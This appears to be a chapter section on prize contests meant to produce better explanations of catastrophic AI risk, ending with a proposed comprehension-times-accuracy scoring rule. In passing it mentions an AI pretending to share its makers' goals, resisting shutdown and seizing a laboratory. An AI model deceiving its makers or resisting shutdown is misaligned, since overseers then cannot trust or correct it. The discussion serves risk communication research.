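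In November 2026, MIRI launched a campaign called "Do Not Accept", with a film meant for cinemas and planned outdoor advertising in New York. In *rcc's Shortform* on LessWrong, rcc (2026) welcomed the campaign but doubted that the film would convince anyone new to the subject. According to rcc, neither the film nor the campaign's website defines superintelligence, so viewers may confuse it with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI in general.

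The bigger complaint was that the film says superintelligence threatens everything we love but doesn't explain why. Its emotional force comes from the thought of human extinction, which most people already agree would be bad, but it doesn't connect extinction to its request to stop superintelligence. Judged by the five questions, the film fails to define its main term and leaves out the step that everything else depends on.

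Caleb Biddulph, another user, thought the film was fine and replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know from films like *The Terminator* that AI might kill everyone. He argued that many people respond better when the emotional appeal comes before the arguments. Seth Herd added that even a bare reminder of the problem means something to people who have followed the news. The film's critic, rcc, accepted that emotional appeals can work but said they have to be connected to something. rcc thought the average person associates today's AI with bad helpdesk chatbots and finds the connection with the Terminator far-fetched.

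Biddulph and Herd are probably right about familiarity, since few Americans can have missed the claim after September that AI might kill us all. But people who know the claim may not know any reason for it, and those who rely on *The Terminator* for one will imagine a machine that hates us. The September audience had heard the claim too, and its next question was "how?". The film can work as a reminder for people who already accept the argument, but it works for everyone else only if they visit the website.

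Both sides were guessing about viewers, and a small test would help. MIRI could show the film to 50 strangers and ask each what superintelligence is and why it might be dangerous. If most couldn't answer, MIRI could still fit one more sentence into the film: "Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at almost everything, and they don't yet know how to keep it under control." That sentence takes less than ten seconds to say, defines what MIRI wants to stop, and gives a reason to worry about it, although it still doesn't explain how losing control would lead to everyone's death.

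## Can prize competitions produce better explanations?

Since 2022, several organisations have run open contests for better explanations of catastrophic AI risk, or something similar, with prizes ranging from a $100 gift card to $1.5 million. The contests drew hundreds of entries, including at least one that would probably not exist otherwise. But there is hardly any evidence on whether the winners explain the risk better than earlier attempts.

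### Twenty thousand dollars for short arguments

In the spring of 2022, the AI Safety Arguments Competition offered $20,000 for short arguments that AI safety matters. People could send in paragraphs of any length or one-liners of at most 25 words. They had to write for policymakers, technology executives or machine learning researchers, not the general public. The organisers planned to reward 20 to 40 entries for being both effective and sound. They ruled out misleading arguments and promised to test the entries on each audience afterwards.

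Many people posted their entries as public comments, and the quality varied a lot. In one of the better ones, ants invent human beings and tell them to make lots of food. The ants forbid the use of anteaters, but the humans start a farm and drown the colony when they water the crops. This improves on the usual anthill comparison because the ants create the beings that destroy them, but it still suggests that the danger comes from a careless order.

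Other entries contained mistakes. One, written for politicians, gave the volume of a human brain as 0.11 cubic metres, or 110 litres, which is more than the volume of most people's whole bodies. In another, the entrant wrote that most AI experts think AI is much more likely than climate change to wipe out humanity. When somebody doubted this, the entrant traced the claim to a news article, which linked to a paper that didn't clearly support it.

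The Center for AI Safety, which ran the competition and later published the Statement on AI Risk, received more than 800 entries. Twenty-nine volunteers made a first selection, which the staff reviewed and fact-checked. That August, the center published roughly the best tenth of the entries in random order. When a reader asked for a ranking, an organiser replied that they didn't have enough data to rank the top 80 or so, and that the best argument depends on the audience anyway. The promised audience tests could have supplied that data, but none appear in the announcement of the results.

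On the same day, the Center offered another $20,000, this time for explanations that people could follow without having read a book or technical paper on AI safety. It would pay $2,000 each for up to ten articles, videos or other works, and expected most of them to take less than half an hour to read or watch. It would not reward anything it believed to be false or misleading. The organisers later said that they had been awarding prizes all along and would publish the results in January 2023, but a reader was still asking for the results after that.

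### The objection to paying for persuasion

The competition annoyed some readers of LessWrong. One complained that the organisers were paying for arguments that convince people, whether or not they are true, and that nobody could win by arguing that AI risk is no big deal. He thought asking for one-liners made this worse. He accepted that the contest might be worthwhile, but he wanted people who do this sort of thing to face some criticism, so that nobody does it lightly. The moderators moved the announcement off the front page, which they reserve for posts that try to explain something rather than persuade.

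Some users replied that the stakes justified the contest. They argued that if the world is in danger and careful reasoning has failed to win people over, those who know the subject best ought to learn to persuade. But a sceptic who thought that panic about AI would do great harm could use the same argument to defend one-sided slogans. Another user pointed out that most political movements have people who write slogans. Somebody answered that movements also throw out dissenters, so a practice being common among movements doesn't make it a good idea.

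The organisers had a better answer, that they wanted only arguments that were both sound and effective. This deals with false entries but not with one-sidedness, because 80 sound arguments for worrying about AI can still mislead a reader who never sees the sound arguments against. For example, a politician who read only the winning entries might never learn why the superforecasters who studied Joseph Carlsmith's report expected people to contain the trouble.

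Several users therefore proposed rewarding the best arguments on both sides. One suggested that this might even persuade more sceptics, because they could see the best case for their own view that a cash prize had produced. An opponent thought it would pay for persuasive rhetoric for the other side, and that the two sets of arguments might cancel out. Someone replied that they would cancel out only if being right gave neither side an advantage.

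A correct argument probably has some advantage, but the experiments on plain wording suggest that good writing can also help a false claim. Another user proposed paying for refutations of the entries, which seems safer, since somebody would soon have noticed the mistake about the 110-litre brain. One of the organisers said he might be willing to open the contest to both sides, but when the Center published the results, it described them as arguments for the importance of AI safety.

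### Paying people to disagree

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered much larger prizes to people who could change its own estimates. Beckstead, who announced the contest, put the chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control at 15% if AGI arrives by 2070. An analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35% would earn $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million.

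Reassuring arguments had a slight advantage under these rules. A probability of 15% means odds of 15 to 85. Lowering it to 3% divides the odds by about 6, while raising it to 75% multiplies them by 17. Winning the top prize with a warning would therefore take much stronger evidence than winning it with a reassurance.

Beckstead recognised that entrants might not trust people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk to admit the spending was a mistake. So a panel of superforecasters would independently review some entries and could recommend prizes for people the Fund had passed over. Nobody found out how well this worked, because FTX went bankrupt that November and the Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

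Open Philanthropy (2023) revived the idea with $225,000 in prizes, partly to encourage people to publish work they had started for the Future Fund's contest. Its employees judged the essays. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranged from about 5% to 50%, and they stayed anonymous so that entrants couldn't tailor essays to a particular judge's beliefs. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on how much it changed a judge's beliefs and one-third on how well it clarified the underlying concepts.

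The contest drew 135 entries, and most of the winners argued that the danger was smaller or further off than Open Philanthropy thought. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that one of the two $50,000 first prizes went to an essay about interest rates. People who expect to be very rich or dead in a few years have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise if investors expect powerful AI soon. The essay argued from current rates that investors didn't expect it in the next 30 years. Another winner argued that an AI is, by default, less than 1% likely to pretend to share its makers' goals.

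So a contest can reward the other side, but it is less clear whether the judges learned much from this one. In the discussion that followed, Schukraft said the winning entries hadn't collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". Zvi Mowshowitz, who had published a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay, complained that readers couldn't tell which of its points the judges had found useful and which they had rejected. Matthew Barnett objected that news of powerful AI might make investors more eager to invest, which could lower interest rates instead of raising them. Schukraft had already conceded that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners.

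The essays were also meant for specialists. An argument that changes the mind of someone who works on AI risk may be useless to someone who wants to know what a superintelligence is.

The AI Futures Project asked for criticism of *AI 2027* on a smaller budget. Its *About Us* page offers $100 for finding an error in its work, at least $250 for changing the team's minds about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. A follow-up post, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, reported almost a million visitors to the website within a few weeks, two confirmed bets with sceptics and one new scenario from a reader. In that scenario, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay superintelligence into the next decade.

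The AI Futures Project replied that each of these shocks might have a 30% chance of happening, which is too low for any of them to appear in a story about the most likely course of events, but that at least one would probably happen. If the shocks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and the chance of all three is under 3%. The original story therefore leaves out something that will probably happen, while the reader's version includes a combination that almost certainly won't. This sort of exchange can help people understand the forecast better than either story would alone.

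### Films, memes and hopeful futures

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on the risks and benefits of powerful technologies, has run several contests for a wider audience. Its 2022 worldbuilding contest asked for plausible and attractive visions of 2045, in which AGI has existed for at least five years and there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes. Teams had to submit a timeline, two short stories, answers to a long list of questions, and a piece of art, music or video. FLI ran the contest in response to the "overwhelmingly dystopian" futures in the media, according to its *Worldbuilding competition* page.

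FLI also hoped that the entries would improve its own messages. It worried that a very vivid picture of a risk makes people react to the possibility of disaster and ignore its probability, so it wanted believable good news to present alongside the bad.

But a rule that the future must turn out well can make the entries less accurate. Several commenters on the announcement expected AGI to upend the world within a year or two, so they didn't think any story that followed the rules could be plausible. Another compared the contest to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about Covid-19. The writers would have made the virus less infectious and the vaccines better than they were, and a government that planned around their stories would have made bad decisions. The commenter advised FLI to have entrants start from a realistic future and describe how people could improve it. A contest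 for stories about catastrophe has the opposite problem, because its writers have a reason to make AI as dangerous and people as helpless as the plot requires.

In 2024 FLI held a contest about the dangers. The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) asked for works in any medium that would explain what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity. Nine judges scored the entries on three criteria:

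- how effectively they conveyed the risks to their intended audience, which mattered most;
- whether they were scientifically accurate and plausible;
- how easily many different people could find and enjoy them.

The winner was *Writing Doom*, a short film by Suzy Shepherd about a team of television writers who have to make a superintelligence the villain of their next season. A newcomer with a PhD in machine learning helps them work out how and why it would act. This is a clever response to the problem that stories about AI sound like fiction, because the characters are openly inventing a story and can object when a step seems implausible. The judges liked it so much that FLI added a grand prize of $20,000 to the $50,000 it had planned to give away.

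The contest also seems to have produced at least one explanation that would not otherwise exist. The maker of another winning entry, a video interview with Yoshua Bengio, wrote that Bengio probably wouldn't have taken part without the contest.

The judges commented a lot on production quality and length. One struggled to stay engaged with an animated guide that ran for an hour and 20 minutes. Another enjoyed a management game about an AI company but was left confused about how its risks led to harm, and the game still received an honourable mention. Most of the nine judges worked in communications, ethics or compliance, so they were better able to judge whether an entry was attractive than whether a machine learning researcher would accept it. They also knew much more about the subject than the intended audience, and FLI's announcement of the winners doesn't report any test on ordinary viewers.

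Two later FLI contests put less weight on accuracy. In 2025, Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest* offered more than $100,000 for works based on Anthony Aguirre's essay against building AGI and superintelligence. Aguirre and his colleagues at FLI judged how well each entry engaged with the essay, how skilfully it was made, and how easily it could reach people. Accuracy was not a separate criterion, so an entry that repeated a mistake in the essay would not have been marked down for it.

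The following March, *New AI vs. Cancer essay + meme contest* (mmfli, 2026) announced an FLI contest for memes about an essay on AI and cancer. FLI offered a $100 gift card for any meme that got at least 1,000 likes, plus $500 for the most popular one. Likes are easy to count, but people can like a meme because it is funny without thinking about the argument.

Other contests have been smaller. *AI Fables Writing Contest Winners* reports between 33 and 40 submissions over about two months, from both beginners and regular fiction writers. The first prize was $1,500.

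Existential Hope, a project of the Foresight Institute, offered $10,000 in 2026 for the best short piece of media about a realistic, hopeful future, with a deadline of 1 November. The judging criteria include clarity, creativity and how widely people would share the piece. Another criterion combines accuracy with optimism, so an accurate entry with bad news would do poorly. The project's team chose the finalists, and members of the Foresight community voted for the winner. Earlier that year, Existential Hope's *We're giving away $10K to map AI futures worth building* (2026) invited students and beginners to take a free 90-minute course and then describe a world that AI had changed for the better.

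Since September 2026, when a huge audience asked how AI could kill everyone, nobody seems to have announced a major prize for the best answer.

| Contest | Prize money | Entries | Prize money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Arguments, 2022 | $20,000 | over 800 | about $25 |
| FLI worldbuilding, 2022 | at least $100,000 | 144 | about $700 |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | $225,000 | 135 | about $1,700 |
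| *Superintelligence Imagined*, 2024 | $70,000 | over 180 | about $390 |

The cheapest contest had by far the most entries, presumably because a one-liner takes a few minutes to write and entrants could also submit ones written by other people. A large number of entries therefore mainly shows that a contest was easy to enter.

### A prize for being clear and accurate

A contest could measure whether people understand an explanation instead of having judges guess. Suppose an organisation invites texts of up to 400 words that explain either how AI could cause a catastrophe or why it probably won't. After a first selection, 100 adults with no training read each finalist's text, do something else for ten minutes and then take a test without looking back. They explain in their own words how the catastrophe is supposed to happen and answer questions about the argument's four claims, which concern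 the AI's capability, its goals, its means to act and people's inability to stop it. The comprehension score is the share of correct answers, from 0 to 1.

Six experts score the text's accuracy, also from 0 to 1. Three of them take the risk seriously and three doubt it. They could use the five questions for judging a simplified scenario, such as whether each step follows from the last and whether the text admits uncertainty. They don't score whether they agree with the conclusion. The organisers then multiply the two scores:

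prize score = comprehension × accuracy

Nobody asks the readers whether the text convinced them, because that would reward persuasion again. The organisers could measure credibility separately and publish the results, which would show whether the clearest and most accurate texts are also the ones people believe.

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Entry | Comprehension | Accuracy | Average of the two | Product |
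|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical summary | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Vivid story | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Plain account | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

If the organisers averaged the scores, the vivid story would win, because its clarity would make up for its mistakes. Open Philanthropy's rule added the scores, so an essay with full marks for changing beliefs and none for clarifying concepts could still have scored 67 out of 100. If the organisers multiplied the scores instead, the plain account would win, and a text that scored zero on either quality would score zero overall.

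Multiplying the scores also gives entrants a reason to improve their weaker one. If the writer of the vivid story raises its accuracy score by 0.1, the product rises by 0.09. Raising its comprehension score by 0.1 would add only 0.04.

The rule still lets a high score on one quality partly make up for a low score on the other. If the vivid story's accuracy were 0.45 instead of 0.40, it would score about 0.41 and beat the plain account, even though the experts gave it less than half marks for accuracy. The organisers should therefore also set a minimum for each score, such as 0.5.

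### How entrants could game it

If the test covered only what the text contained, the easiest way to win would be to say almost nothing. "Some people think AI could become dangerous, and others disagree" is clear and accurate. It might score 0.98 for comprehension and 1 for accuracy, which would beat every serious entry. The organisers can prevent this by giving everyone the same questions about all four claims, whatever the text covers.

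They also need to subtract what people already knew, especially after months of news about AI. A comparison group could take the test without reading anything. If r is the share of correct answers among readers and b is the share in the comparison group, the comprehension score becomes (r − b)/(1 − b). If the comparison group got 40% right, readers of the empty sentence would also get about 40% right, so it would score about zero. For the plain account to score 0.65, its readers would need to get 79% right, because (0.79 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.65.

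An entrant could also guess the questions and write a text that drills the answers. The organisers should keep the questions secret and include some about new situations. For example, they might ask what it would mean for the argument if a company planted errors in its AI agents' work and the staff caught every one. A reader who has only memorised "AI may resist shutdown" won't know how to answer that.

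Entrants could raise their accuracy scores by putting "might" in every sentence, since an expert can hardly call "AI might seize a laboratory" false. The best defence is to ask readers which steps in the account have already happened, which people expect and which the writer has imagined. Readers won't be able to tell if the text hedges everything equally.

One-sided texts are harder to deal with. During the argument over the 2022 competition, a LessWrong user suggested testing whether readers could answer questions as someone worried about AI would. The organisers could also ask readers to answer questions as a sceptic would. An entrant who explains only one side would then lose marks for comprehension, whichever side it is.

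The experts might be one-sided too. Suppose believers give a warning 0.9 for accuracy and sceptics give it 0.3, while both groups give another text 0.6. Both texts average 0.6, although only the second satisfies both groups. Scoring each text by the lower of the two groups' averages would give the warning 0.3 and the other text 0.6. But three sceptics could then reduce any warning's score to zero, and three believers could do the same to any reassurance.

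A critic of one of Open Philanthropy's winning essays noticed a similar weakness in how it combined estimates: a single answer of 0% would have made the overall result zero. To guard against this, the organisers could require experts to identify the sentence they object to and explain why. They could also mix in a few test texts with known errors, some favouring the warning and others the reassurance. An expert who catches only the other side's errors shouldn't score the real entries.

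Luck could also decide the winner. If individual readers' scores typically differ from the average by about 0.25, the average of 100 readers is uncertain by about plus or minus 0.05. Even if the experts' scores were exactly right, the plain account's product could then be from 0.36 to 0.42 and the vivid story's from 0.34 to 0.38. The organisers should therefore retest the top few entries on a larger group of new readers.

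Testing every entry this way would be too expensive. At $5 per reader, 100 readers for each of 800 entries would cost $400,000, which is 20 times the prize money in the 2022 competition. If volunteers first narrowed the entries to 20 finalists, testing those would cost $10,000, and retesting the best three on 400 new readers each would add $6,000. The $16,000 total excludes the comparison group and the experts' fees, but is less than the $20,000 that FLI added for *Writing Doom*.
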